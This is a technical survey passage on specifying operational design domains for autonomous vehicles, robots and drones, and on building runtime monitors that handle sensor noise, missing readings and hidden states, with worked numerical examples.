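The proposal's example is a care-home robot told to visit three residents before 15:00. The operational layer blocks one visit because a clinical procedure is under way in the room, and allows the robot through a dim corridor only at reduced speed. The domain includes permissions and social rules as well as physical conditions, so a robot can be outside the domain in a room where it could move safely.

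The paper reports no experiments. It illustrates the arithmetic with assumed success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers. Adding up the failure probabilities, as for the shuttle's chain, gives a guarantee of only 0.77 for all three layers together. With the further assumption that each layer works better on plans the earlier layers have approved, the result is 0.857. Bensalem and colleagues chose these inputs with published results in mind, but nobody measured them on such a robot.

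The illustration also contains errors. The paper presents one formula as a lower bound, but it gives 0.830 when the exact result for the same inputs is 0.826. The formula is an upper bound, because it counts a failure of all three layers as a success. The paper also describes 0.826 and 0.857 as exact values of the same probability, so their inputs cannot all be true of one robot. These errors do not affect the simple sum or the chain rule.

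Bensalem and colleagues' argument that three layers are necessary is hard to test, because they would count even a single component as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries if it made all the checks in the right order. Their case for making the boundaries visible is more convincing, since auditors can then measure each layer's failures separately. Those measurements would still be difficult, because standard statistical tests require independence and each step of an agent's work depends on the previous ones. Developers would also have to estimate the probabilities again whenever they replaced the language model.

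The paper also proposes contracts whose guarantees weaken in proportion to how far an assumption is violated. The fog sensor works similarly, with a 15 m bound in permitted visibility and a 30 m bound in somewhat thicker fog. Developers can measure a visibility violation in metres. For a language model's plans, they would need a measure of how much two plans differ in meaning, and Bensalem and colleagues say that no suitable measure exists yet.

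## How can limits be set when nobody knows where the system stops working?

The shuttle's developers wrote its contracts around a visibility limit of 100 m, but first they had to choose that number. According to Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, every system has an operational design domain that follows from its design, whether or not anyone has written it down. They add that testing gives assurance only for the parts of this domain it covers. Developers therefore have to discover the limit, at least in part. They can exclude conditions in which the system cannot work, estimate the risk in each condition and set the limit where it becomes too high, or learn a boundary from recorded or simulated runs.

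### Excluding what cannot work

In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri start with the whole operational domain and remove the parts where the vehicle would be unsafe. The method comes from the company SETLabs and DLR, the German Aerospace Center. Engineers first use regulations, traffic rules and safety needs to work out what the vehicle's manoeuvres require, and from that, what the sensors must achieve, such as a minimum range. They then measure how the range varies with the weather, the light and the choice of sensors, and exclude the conditions in which it is too short.

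The paper's example is a lane-keeping system that may drive at up to 130 km/h under a UN regulation. At that speed, the vehicle needs a forward detection range of at least 150 m. Eichenseer and colleagues measured these ranges in a driving simulator:

| Sensors | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 204.8 m | 135.0 m |
| Camera and lidar | 204.8 m | 193.4 m |

With only a camera, the vehicle's range at night is 15 m short of the regulation's minimum, so its developers have to add lidar or exclude night driving. The paper's rule for the camera-only vehicle bans night driving at speeds up to 130 km/h, which seems broader than necessary. The minimum range depends on speed, so a lower speed limit at night might have been enough.

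The shuttle's limit could have come from a similar calculation. If the shuttle takes one second to react at 50 km/h and then brakes at 3 m/s², which is gentle enough for standing passengers, it needs about 46 m to stop. If its lidar detects a pedestrian in dark clothes at half the optical range, the optical range must be at least 92 m, which the developers might round up to 100 m.

This reasoning is more useful for ruling conditions out than for approving them. Below 92 m, the shuttle cannot stop in time for a pedestrian in its path. Above 92 m, it has enough distance to stop, but its software might still misclassify the pedestrian as a signpost. Eichenseer and colleagues therefore treat the result as a preliminary specification that reduces testing.

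### Choosing a limit from assessed risk

Eichenseer and colleagues contrast their method with one by Lee and colleagues, who set limits from statistical data and a preset risk threshold. The result depends heavily on what the threshold applies to. Suppose the shuttle's developers accept one crash per million kilometres and have these estimates:

| Visibility | Share of driving | Crashes per million km |
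|---|---|---|
| above 200 m | 97% | 0.5 |
| 150 to 200 m | 2% | 1 |
| 100 to 150 m | 0.9% | 4 |
| 50 to 100 m | 0.1% | 20 |

The limit is 150 m if every band has to meet the threshold, but it could be 50 m if only the average has to, because the average over all four bands is 0.56 crashes per million kilometres. Passengers in the thickest fog would then face 20 times the accepted risk. Applying the threshold to each band protects them better, although the average within a wide band can still hide a higher risk in part of it.

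Operators often lack the failure rates that this method needs. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine-learning components, points out that runtime monitors typically report only whether a constraint is violated, not the probability of failure. It can also be uncertain whether a context such as rain applied. A crash in drizzle might count towards the rate for rain or for dry weather, depending on who classified it.

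### Drawing a boundary around recorded scenes

Once a fleet has driven for some time, developers can derive a boundary from the conditions it has driven in. Christensen and colleagues implemented a method for this in an open-source tool called autoSAFE. Each recorded scene is a list of attribute values, such as visibility, speed and rain rate. The developers label scenes as inside the domain and, where they have examples, outside it. The program removes duplicates, then uses the remaining inside scenes as anchor points.

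The program then calculates how close any new set of conditions x is to each anchor:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ · Σₖ ((xₖ − aᵢₖ) / wᵢₖ)²)

Here aᵢₖ is the value of attribute k at anchor i, and wᵢₖ is a width that determines how far the anchor's influence extends. The result is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. A second formula combines the results for all N anchors into a single score, the affinity:

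α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

Suppose the shuttle has only two anchors, at visibilities of 150 m and 170 m, each with a width of 10 m. At 160 m, each anchor contributes 0.61 and the affinity is 0.85. At 140 m, the affinity is 0.61, almost all of it from the nearer anchor. At 110 m, the affinity is 0.0003 because the fleet has no records from fog that thick, though the shuttle might drive through it safely.

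The program sets the widths automatically from the distances between neighbouring anchors, so that anchors in well-covered regions reach across the gaps and isolated anchors have little influence. If a scene labelled as outside still has too high an affinity, the program repeatedly narrows the anchor that contributes most to it until the affinity is low enough.

Developers set the cut-off using permitted scenes that they held back. They first choose the share of permitted scenes that they are willing to exclude by mistake, such as 10%. With 999 scenes held back, the cut-off is the 100th lowest affinity among them. If scenes in service come from the same distribution, at most 10% of the permitted ones will fall below it. This guarantee limits false alarms but not the share of unpermitted scenes that are missed.

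### How well the method reproduces known boundaries

Christensen and colleagues first used artificial domains whose true shape they knew. They measured overlap as the area shared by the true and calculated domains, divided by the total area the two covered. With 1,000 anchors and a cut-off of 0.5, the overlap was 0.855 for a domain made of two separate discs, compared with 0.488 for the convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the anchors. For a banana-shaped domain, it was 0.775, compared with 0.338 for the convex hull.

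Two standard statistical methods, kernel density estimation and a Gaussian mixture model, separated inside from outside points slightly better on all four two-dimensional shapes. A five-dimensional domain was much harder, and the cut-off of 0.5 admitted 86% of the points outside it. Cut-offs calculated from held-back scenes worked far better, excluding at least 93.6% of outside points across three domains, including the five-dimensional one.

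The researchers then tested the method on prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 anchors for the vertical component and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99% of the test points the method admitted were inside the known domain. But it also rejected 41% of the test points inside the vertical component's domain and 54% of those inside the horizontal one's, even though the cut-offs were chosen to exclude only 10% of permitted scenes. The rejection rates were higher because the 10% refers to scenes like the recorded ones, while many test points lay in permitted regions that no recorded aircraft had visited.

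In another test, the researchers excluded the part of the vertical domain where encounters have at most 300 ft of vertical separation and at most eight seconds to the closest approach. The convex hull wrongly admitted 54.7% of the test points there. The new method admitted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it also had recorded scenes from the excluded region. The researchers chose this region themselves, so the test measured how well the method reproduces a given gap, not whether the collision-avoidance system fails there.

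Christensen and colleagues' comparison excludes neural networks that detect unfamiliar inputs. Such a detector needs its own training and safety assurance, and they think it would need an operational design domain too. Their method produces the same boundary from the same data in any order, apart from tiny rounding differences, so an auditor can reproduce the boundary. They say the earlier aviation method of Kaakai and colleagues does not offer this consistency. Reproducibility is a good reason to prefer the simpler method for certification, but the comparison does not show whether a neural detector would be more accurate.

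### Learning from simulated failures

Recorded scenes show the conditions a system has already met, while simulations can also show those in which it fails. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021), Torfah, Junges and colleagues used simulated failures to find safe conditions for TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing. TaxiNet is a neural network that uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centre line, and a controller steers by this estimate. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 m of the line in 10 seconds and stay there.

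The researchers ran 500 simulations with different weather, times of day and starting positions. They kept only attributes that an aircraft could reliably observe in service, and advised against using the camera images, since a monitor should not depend on the component it checks. They labelled each moment by whether the aircraft mostly met the requirement over a period of ten time steps, starting five steps later. The delay gave the monitor time to warn before the aircraft strayed. They then used these examples to train a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in "alarm" or "no alarm".

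The first tree used weather, time of day and starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow caused errors in the network. Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the 1,000 ft markers, where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the centre line. The researchers added skid marks as an attribute and trained a second tree, which raised an alarm after the aircraft had spent ten time steps on the marks. A safe controller then steered the aircraft back to the centre.

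The simulator supplied the position of the skid marks, whereas a real aircraft would need a runway map or another sensor to locate them. Even the researchers' coarse categories for time, cloud, rain and starting position produce 3,072 combinations, so 500 simulations could cover at most a sixth of them. The paper illustrates the monitors' behaviour with example runs but gives no rates of misses or false alarms.

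*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) presents a more general framework and evaluates it on an automated-driving case study. Its monitors use observable quantities to predict whether a system is about to leave its domain. Developers run the system with a trial monitor, collect the cases it predicted wrongly, and use them to train a better one.

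Cluitmans (2025) restates the definition behind this work in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*. A sequence of observations belongs to the domain only if every run that could have produced it remains safe for the next d steps. The definition therefore requires that the conditions predict safe behaviour and that the vehicle can observe them.

According to Cluitmans, Torfah's group later trained several decision trees and combined their answers by majority vote or by choosing the least risky action. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) cites a 2024 follow-up by Junges, Seshia and Torfah, in which the learning program handles uncertainty and chooses its own examples. Cluitmans tested a variant of the framework on simulated cars that had to avoid a parked car and braked whenever the monitor raised an alarm. Simple scenarios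 produced very few collisions and a stable alarm rate. In more complex scenarios, the trees fitted their training examples too closely and raised alarms far more often than collisions occurred.

### The cost of dropping an attribute

A domain that uses only observable attributes may have to omit one that matters. Let x stand for the attributes that the vehicle can observe and y for one that it cannot. The developers can then define the domain cautiously or permissively:

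- cautious: {x | (x, y) is safe for every possible y}
- permissive: {x | (x, y) is safe for at least one possible y}

If safety at some value of x depends on y, which the vehicle cannot measure, the cautious domain excludes some safe cases and the permissive one admits some unsafe cases. No rule based on x alone can avoid both errors, because the vehicle cannot distinguish between situations with the same value of x.

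Black ice is a good example, since the shuttle can measure the air temperature but not the ice. Suppose it would operate for 1,000 hours in winter, 600 of them at 3 °C or above and free of ice. Of the 250 hours between 0 and 3 °C, two are icy. Of the 150 hours below 0 °C, 18 are icy. The developers can choose between these limits:

| Temperature limit | Safe hours lost | Icy hours admitted |
|---|---|---|
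| none | 0 | 20 |
| at least 0 °C | 132 | 2 |
| at least 3 °C | 380 | 0 |

Avoiding all 20 icy hours also rules out 380 safe ones, or 39% of the safe hours. An additional observable attribute would reduce this loss if it helped to predict ice. For example, reports from the road operator might identify most of the cold hours in which the road was dry. In the TaxiNet study, adding skid marks as an attribute had a similar effect, because it separated runs that the first monitor could not distinguish.

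The same conflict appears in training data when identical observations lead to different outcomes. Torfah and colleagues suggest labelling them all unsafe if any of the runs was unsafe, or averaging how far each run was from violating the requirement. Averaging can hide a severe violation. If 19 runs stay within the limit by 1 m and one exceeds it by 5 m, the average is 0.7 m on the safe side.

Torfah and colleagues argue against fully cautious monitors because people start to ignore frequent alarms. They prefer to permit both kinds of error but give more weight to misses. If a miss counts as w times as bad as a false alarm, and p is the probability of a violation given the observations, an alarm is worthwhile when:

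p > 1 / (1 + w)

With w = 20, the threshold is 4.8%. The shuttle would stop below 0 °C, where the chance of ice is 12%, but continue between 0 and 3 °C, where the chance is 0.8%. With w = 200, the threshold falls to 0.5% and the shuttle would stop in both ranges. The temperature limit therefore depends on w, which is a judgement about harm, like the accepted risk ε. A monitor trained this way is not sound, because it is designed to allow some misses.

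### Is a boundary drawn from data a safety boundary?

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that the boundary reflects where the data are dense, so unsafe conditions in the records stay inside it and safe conditions missing from the records stay outside. This contradicts their description of affinity as offering "a measure of proximity to known safe conditions". Whoever labels the scenes has to judge safety, and the researchers did not test how wrong labels affect the result. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) similarly distinguishes inputs unlike the training data from inputs that cause errors.

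Sparse data mostly make the boundary too cautious, as in the aircraft tests, but they can also make it unsafe. The anchors' widths cover the gaps between recorded scenes, so the method can miss a dangerous range of conditions narrower than a gap. If low sun blinds the shuttle's cameras only at angles between 14 and 16 degrees, and the fleet recorded scenes at 12 and 18 degrees but none in between, the calculated domain may well include the dangerous angles. More attributes make such gaps more common. With ten levels for each attribute, five attributes give 100,000 combinations and eight give 100 million.

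More scenes do not help if the records omit the attribute that causes the failure. The learning program could not have identified skid marks as the problem from a million more simulations described only by weather, time of day and starting position. A new hazard, such as a road surface that reflects headlights, can also appear after the recording ends. Christensen and colleagues drew their anchors and test points from the same sources, so their results do not cover such changes.

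Rare failures are the hardest problem, because dangerous conditions can look safe for years. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 shuttles drives without a visibility limit, each making ten ten-minute trips a day at 50 km/h. The fleet covers about 30 million km a year, of which 0.1%, or 30,000 km, is in fog with 50 to 100 m of visibility. At the rate in the earlier table, 20 crashes per million kilometres, it would average 0.6 crashes a year in that fog. The chance of a year without any is e^(−0.6), or about 55%. After such a year, the developers could label every foggy scene as safe, and the program would include this fog in the domain.

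Showing that driving in the fog is safe would take far longer. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T kilometres is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million kilometres takes about 3 million km without a crash. The fleet would need about 100 years to drive that far in such fog. Developers can learn sooner from more frequent warning signs, such as pedestrians that the lidar detects late. They can also rely on the stopping-distance calculation, which rules out driving when visibility is below 92 m without needing crash data.

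## What can a monitor conclude from noisy readings?

Once the shuttle's developers have chosen a limit, a monitor has to check it throughout every trip. If the monitor tested each reading separately, a wisp of fog lasting half a second could stop the shuttle. The developers might therefore prefer a rule that accounts for duration, such as "visibility never stays below 100 m for three seconds".

### Writing a rule over time

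Developers can write such rules in signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for quantities that change over time. It combines comparisons, such as "visibility ≥ 100", with "and", "or", "not" and operators such as "always". Another operator, "eventually [0, 3]", requires a statement to hold at some moment between now and three seconds from now. The shuttle's rule becomes:

always (eventually [0, 3] (visibility ≥ 100))

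With one reading a second, the monitor checks four readings at a time, taken at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and at least one of them must be 100 m or more. This check is slightly weaker than the English rule because nothing measures visibility between readings. Fog that lasts from 0.5 to 3.6 seconds breaks the English rule but produces only three low readings. The developers could raise the alarm after three low readings in a row, but fog lasting just over two seconds would cause false alarms.

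The rule also delays some verdicts. After the first low reading, the monitor may need three more seconds to determine whether visibility recovers in time, and at 50 km/h the shuttle travels 42 m in those seconds. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, extended the logic to such unfinished records, which may not yet show whether the rule was met.

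### What a robustness score shows

Many monitors calculate a robustness score as well as a yes-or-no answer. For "visibility ≥ 100", the score is the visibility minus 100. "Eventually" takes the highest score in its window, and "always" takes the lowest score of all the windows. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this max/min version as the most common in testing and monitoring.

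Suppose the shuttle's sensor reads 112, 98, 96, 97, 104 and 109 m in successive seconds:

| Window | Readings | Highest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 s | 112, 98, 96, 97 m | 112 m | +12 |
| 1 to 4 s | 98, 96, 97, 104 m | 104 m | +4 |
| 2 to 5 s | 96, 97, 104, 109 m | 109 m | +9 |

The lowest of these is +4, so the readings satisfy the rule by a margin of 4 m. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) explains this kind of score as the amount of noise that can be added to a signal before the verdict changes.

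A positive score does not prove that the true visibility satisfied the rule. If the reading of 104 m was 5 m too high and the others were correct, visibility was below 100 m at four readings in a row. A certain conclusion requires comparing the score with an error bound. With the shuttle's bound of 15 m, the rule was certainly satisfied if the score is at least 15 and certainly broken if the score is below −15. Any score in between, including +4, is inconclusive.

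### Searching for true values that fit

In their 2022 paper on signal temporal logic, Finkbeiner and colleagues criticize score-based monitors for ignoring the relation between successive errors, which makes the verdicts very pessimistic. Their own monitor treats the true values as unknowns and works as follows:

1. It writes each reading as the true value plus the shared offset and fresh noise, mᵢ = xᵢ + o + eᵢ.
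2. It adds the bounds, which for the shuttle's sensor are 12 m for the offset and 3 m for the noise.
3. It asks a solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a list of conditions, whether any true values fit the readings and obey the rule.
4. It asks the solver whether any true values fit the readings and break the rule.

If both verdicts are possible, the result is undecided. If only one is possible, the monitor reports it. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that this monitor is exact, which means it is sound and conclusive and always finishes.

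For the three-second rule, however, this search gives the shuttle the same verdicts as the score. The sensor could be reading 15 m too high every time, 12 m from the offset and 3 m from the noise, so the worst case that the score allows for can happen. The search helps with rules that compare different moments or limit a value from both sides, such as the earlier rule against a sudden fall in visibility.

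Exact answers also take more computing time. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. The proof relies on readings so vague that they carry no information, and Finkbeiner and colleagues doubt that anyone would pay for such sensors. On their small example with five time steps, one solver took about 300 milliseconds on a laptop-class processor, and a second solver took 9.4 milliseconds on a faster processor.

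### Why the memory fills up

A monitor that runs all day cannot keep every reading and search through them again each second. *Stream-Based Monitoring with RTLola*, by Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, describes a language and tools for building monitors whose memory must stay within a fixed limit however long they run. In RTLola, readings arrive as input streams, formulas turn them into output streams, and a trigger raises an alarm when a stated condition becomes true.

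*Stream-based Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2024) introduced RLola, a related language in which the formulas can include unknown errors. The monitor's memory use can then grow because the formulas get longer and because the monitor may need to keep old ones.

A formula gets longer when a quantity accumulates. Suppose a warehouse robot works out its position by adding up measured steps, each with fresh noise of up to 1 cm. After n steps, the position contains n unknown errors:

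e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

Since each error is between −1 and 1 cm, the sum of n errors can be anything from −n to n cm. The monitor can therefore replace them with a single term, n·e, and store only the count n. This loses no precision, and RLola can do it automatically for a large class of specifications.

An offset shared by all steps needs a separate term. If a robot takes 100 steps out and 100 steps back, and every step may be too long or too short by the same amount, up to 5 cm, the offset cancels. The remaining uncertainty in its position is 2 m, from up to 1 cm of noise per step. Plain interval arithmetic adds up 6 cm for each of the 200 steps and gives 12 m.

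The monitor may also need to keep old formulas, because later readings can settle verdicts that were left undecided. Suppose the shuttle's sensor reads 107 m, which means that visibility is between 92 and 122 m, so the monitor cannot decide whether it meets the 100 m limit. An hour later, a comparison with an accurate roadside instrument shows that the sensor's offset is 12 m. If the monitor has kept the earlier reading, it can now conclude that visibility was between 92 and 98 m and that the shuttle was outside its operational design domain.

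Finkbeiner and colleagues accept this loss so that the monitor needs only constant memory. The journal version, *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (2026), adds a method that analyses complete recordings afterwards and can find violations that the live monitor missed. This could help the shuttle's operator investigate an incident, but it comes too late to protect the passengers.

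### Simplifying without missing violations

A monitor can merge errors without losing precision only if they affect the stored quantities in the same proportions. A robot that can turn in any direction does not meet this condition, because each step's error affects its two coordinates in a different ratio. The monitor then has to enclose its growing zonotope in a simpler, larger one.

In *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty*, Finkbeiner and colleagues prove when this simplification is safe. It widens the range of possible values equally on both sides, which moves the share of the range beyond the limit towards 50%. So if an alarm requires a share of 50% or less, the simplified monitor raises every alarm that an exact one would. With a higher requirement, it can miss some of those alarms.

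This guarantee only compares a simplified monitor with an exact one. At the paper's setting of 1%, both can still miss a violation, as the shuttle's monitor could at a reading of 114.8 m.

Six simplification methods gave false-alarm rates from 2.5% to 6.6% on the simulated factory robot, averaged over ten runs of 1,000 events. The worst method replaced the zonotope with a box. The choice of method mattered far more for a robot arm.

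### The robot-arm experiment

Krsmanović and colleagues simulated a five-jointed arm that must not enter a certain region. The monitor received joint measurements ten times a second. Its error model followed ISO 5725, a standard on measurement accuracy that separates constant offset from varying noise. The model included rounding, jitter, displaced magnets and faulty calibration. The researchers tested each approach on 20 runs between random points, with several limits on the size of the stored zonotope.

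A conventional monitor always uses the same one of four existing methods to simplify the zonotope. The new monitor chooses among the four each time the zonotope becomes too large. Its planning version predicts the next few readings by extending the recent trend, tries sequences of methods, and picks the sequence whose result stays closest to the unsimplified zonotope. It applies the first method in that sequence and plans again at the next step.

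At a size limit of 150, the false-alarm rates were:

| Choice of method | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Always PCA | 62.11% |
| Always Scott | 39.70% |
| Always Girard | 32.60% |
| Always Combastel | 29.68% |
| Best for the present step | 1.96% |
| Best over predicted readings | 1.78% |
| One small neural network | 5.08% |
| Three networks, with a planner when they disagree | 1.79% |

Most of the improvement came from switching between methods, since looking ahead reduced the rate only from 1.96% to 1.78%. The planner used Scott's method about 86% of the time, although that method did badly alone. Scott's method needs a zonotope of a suitable shape, and Krsmanović and colleagues suspect that occasionally using the other methods restores that shape.

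The neural networks learned to imitate a planner and ran much faster than it did on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. They could choose only among methods that enclose every possible value, so a bad choice could cause a false alarm but could not make the monitor less sound. This is a sensible way to use machine learning in a safety monitor, because its soundness doesn't depend on what the networks have learned.

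There were no misses in about 700,000 events, but the researchers identified misses and false alarms by comparison with a monitor that never simplified its zonotope, not with the arm's true position. If sensor error alone made both monitors raise an alarm while the arm was safe, they did not count the alarm as false. The absence of misses also depends on the error bounds being correct. If a loose magnet on a real arm caused errors outside the assumed range, both monitors could miss the same violation.

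At ten checks a second, even a false-alarm rate of 1.78% would produce about 640 false alarms in an hour during which the arm stays safe, compared with about 10,700 at 29.68%. The alarms would probably cluster when the arm is near the forbidden region, so there would be fewer separate stops than alarms, but the paper doesn't report how many.

### Late, missing and wrong readings

Everything so far assumes that readings arrive on time and in order. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) note that messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that lost data from drones has caused spurious readings. They define a logic for four kinds of fault: loss, repetition, wrong order and corruption.

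Each can mislead a shuttle monitor that waits for four low readings in a row and ignores when the sensor took them:

| Fault | Sent | Received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | low, low, high, low, low | low, low, low, low | false alarm |
| Repetition | low, low, low, high | low, low, low, low, high | false alarm |
| Wrong order | low, low, low, low, high | low, low, low, high, low | miss |
| Corruption | low, low, low, low | low, high, low, low | miss |

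Ferguson and colleagues ask which rules are immune to a given fault. The simpler rule "no reading is ever below 100 m" is immune to repetition and wrong order, because neither changes which values arrive. It is not immune to loss, because the missing reading might have been the only one below 100 m. Accurate time stamps on the readings would expose the first three faults in the table, but a gap would still have to be filled.

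A monitor can fill a gap between readings by assuming a limit on how fast conditions can change. Suppose visibility never changes by more than 5 m a second. A reading of 130 m means visibility is between 115 and 145 m now and will be at least 100 m three seconds later, so the monitor can report "inside" for three seconds without new data. After four seconds the lowest possible value is 95 m, and the verdict becomes undecided. A reading that arrives two seconds late is still useful if the monitor widens its range by 10 m on each side.

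Finkbeiner and colleagues' 2022 monitor can use such assumptions too. In their example, a quantity has to stay at or above 0.2 at five successive moments, but the sensor measures it only at the first and last, with an error of up to 1. Both readings are 0.1, and the solver proves a violation, but the proof doesn't depend on the readings. Under the assumed motion, the quantity's sign reverses over the four steps, plus or minus a disturbance of at most about 0.24. If the quantity starts at 0.2 or more, it must therefore end at 0.04 or less, which is below the limit. A wrong assumption about the motion could make the monitor report a false alarm as a proven violation, so the shuttle's developers would need good evidence for their 5 m a second.

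Corrupted readings are harder to handle because they can exceed any error bound. Finkbeiner, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Monitoring for Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that some outliers do not reflect reality. The 2022 paper suggests, as future work, that the monitor could suppress an alarm if changing a few readings would make the rule hold. With one such change allowed, the shuttle's monitor would need eight low readings in a row, because with only seven, changing the middle one to a high reading would make the rule hold. It would raise the alarm seven seconds after the first low reading instead of three, and the shuttle would travel another 56 m in fog.

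### Rules that no monitor can settle

Some rules remain undecided even with perfect sensors. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, calls a rule monitorable if a definite verdict is always still possible, whatever the monitor has observed so far. For a shuttle that could run forever, the results are:

| Rule | Monitor can confirm it | Monitor can refute it | Monitorable |
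|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility is always at least 100 m | no | yes | yes |
| The shuttle eventually reaches the depot | yes | no | yes |
| Visibility always recovers eventually | no | no | no |
| Visibility always recovers within ten minutes | no | yes | yes |

A finite record can neither refute nor confirm "always recovers eventually", because the current fog might still lift and a later one might be permanent. Adding a deadline makes the claim refutable. The three-second rule already has one, so a monitor with accurate readings can refute it.

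Monitorability is a weak requirement, since a verdict must be possible but the monitor may never reach one. On an endless trip in clear air, for example, the first rule in the table would never be decided. Developers should therefore not assume that a monitor will be useful just because the rule is monitorable.

Sensor error can also make a verdict impossible to reach. If a rule required visibility between 100 and 120 m, no single reading could confirm that the condition was met, because the shuttle's error bound of 15 m leaves a 30 m range of possible values, which is wider than the 20 m band. A reading of 80 m would still prove that the condition was not met, since visibility could be at most 95 m.

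A related question is whether the monitor will eventually detect a hidden fault if one occurs, which Bollig calls diagnosability. Suppose the heater on the shuttle's fog sensor fails and nothing on board measures this directly. The monitor can detect the failure if an error message always follows two seconds later, but not if a failed heater produces the same readings as a working one. In a third case, the failure is certain to become detectable, but only when frost forms, which may take any length of time. Bollig counts this as diagnosable, but passengers need the stricter version, which sets a maximum delay.

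Developers can check monitorability and diagnosability before the shuttle runs if they have a suitable model of its possible behaviour. Bollig warns that once the model includes exact times, questions about what an observer can know quickly become undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer all of them.

### From a drone's limits to a monitor

Writing monitors by hand for a long specification is slow and invites mistakes. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, generate much of the monitor from the specification. The work comes from DLR and Clausthal University of Technology, and one of its two examples is a drone whose neural network looks for people on a landing spot. The network's operational design domain follows its training images:

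- altitude from 20 to 50 m
- speed up to 10 m/s
- pitch and roll between −10 and 10 degrees

An engineer enters the limits in a graphical model of the drone and its surroundings. The tool exports them as a structured text file, and a second program turns each limit into an RTLola trigger. The altitude entry also has warning limits at 25 and 45 m, which become separate triggers.

An engineer still has to match each attribute to a reading by hand. The drone's log gives altitude in millimetres above sea level, whereas the specification gives it in metres above the ground. In the published example, the altitude limits become 200 and 230 m, which implies ground at 180 m. If the engineer forgot to convert the millimetres, the monitor would raise an alarm constantly and somebody would notice. A 10 m error in the ground height would be more dangerous, because the monitor would appear to work while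 every altitude limit was wrong by that amount.

Torens and colleagues propose instead treating the first altitude in the log as zero. This would also cancel any constant offset in the satellite positioning, but any noise in that first reading would shift every later altitude by the same amount.

The monitors were tested on logs from real drone flights, where one trigger detected an altitude violation, and on a simulated Boeing 737 deliberately steered outside its limits. The tests show that the translation works, but the paper gives no rates of misses or false alarms.

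The generated triggers compare raw readings with the limits and do not allow for measurement error. If altitude readings can be off by 3 m, a drone could be at 19 m when the reading is 22 m, and the lower-limit trigger would raise no alarm. If the drone left the area at every warning, the warning limits would serve as a guard band against altitude errors of up to 5 m. Developers could also use RLola to write the offset and noise into the formulas, which would keep the real limits visible in the specification.

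A monitor needs a separate trigger for missing data. A rule that compares each new altitude reading with the 20 m minimum cannot raise an alarm when no reading arrives, so a drone with a failed receiver could descend below the limit undetected. Torens and colleagues conclude that if a sensor is missing or has failed, nobody can establish that the drone is inside its domain, and the drone cannot safely use the neural network.

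## How can a monitor judge conditions that no sensor measures?

Some conditions have no sensor to measure them. Suppose the shuttle's specification excludes flooded roads. The shuttle cannot measure the depth of water ahead, but it has a camera and a program that checks the image for standing water. The program sometimes reports a flood when the road is only wet, and sometimes misses a real one. The monitor therefore has to infer the state of the road from imperfect evidence.

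### From an alarm to a probability

Suppose that 1% of road stretches are flooded on a wet evening, and that the detector raises an alarm on 90% of flooded stretches and 5% of clear ones. Out of 10,000 stretches, 100 are flooded, and 90 of those set off the detector. So do 495 of the 9,900 clear ones. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

P(flooded | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

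The chance of flooding after an alarm is only 15%, because clear stretches are much more common than flooded ones. If the detector stays silent, the chance is 0.1%.

Each alarm multiplies the odds of flooding by 0.9/0.05, or 18. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 18 to 99 after one alarm, and reach 324 to 99 after two, which is a probability of 77%. This assumes that the detector's errors are independent, which is doubtful if the same reflection appears in both images. If a second alarm is 80% likely after a false one and 98% likely after a correct one, the probability of flooding after two alarms is only 18%.

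The 1% figure is a prior, and the operator may know only that the true value is between 0.5% and 2%. One alarm then raises the probability to between 8% and 27%, and a cautious monitor uses 27%.

### A hidden state that changes

A road can flood while the shuttle is approaching it. A hidden Markov model describes such a system with a list of possible states, the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one time step, and the probability of each reading in each state. The next state depends only on the present one. The monitor keeps a belief, which is a probability for every state, and updates it in two steps:

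1. Predict: b⁻(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · P(s → s′)
2. Correct: b(s′) = b⁻(s′) · P(reading | s′) / N

N is the sum of the numerators over all states, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that in heavy rain a clear stretch has a 5% chance of flooding each minute, and that flooded stretches stay flooded. One minute after the first alarm, the prediction step raises the probability that the stretch is flooded from 15% to 20%. A second alarm then raises it to 81%, while no alarm lowers it to 2.5%.

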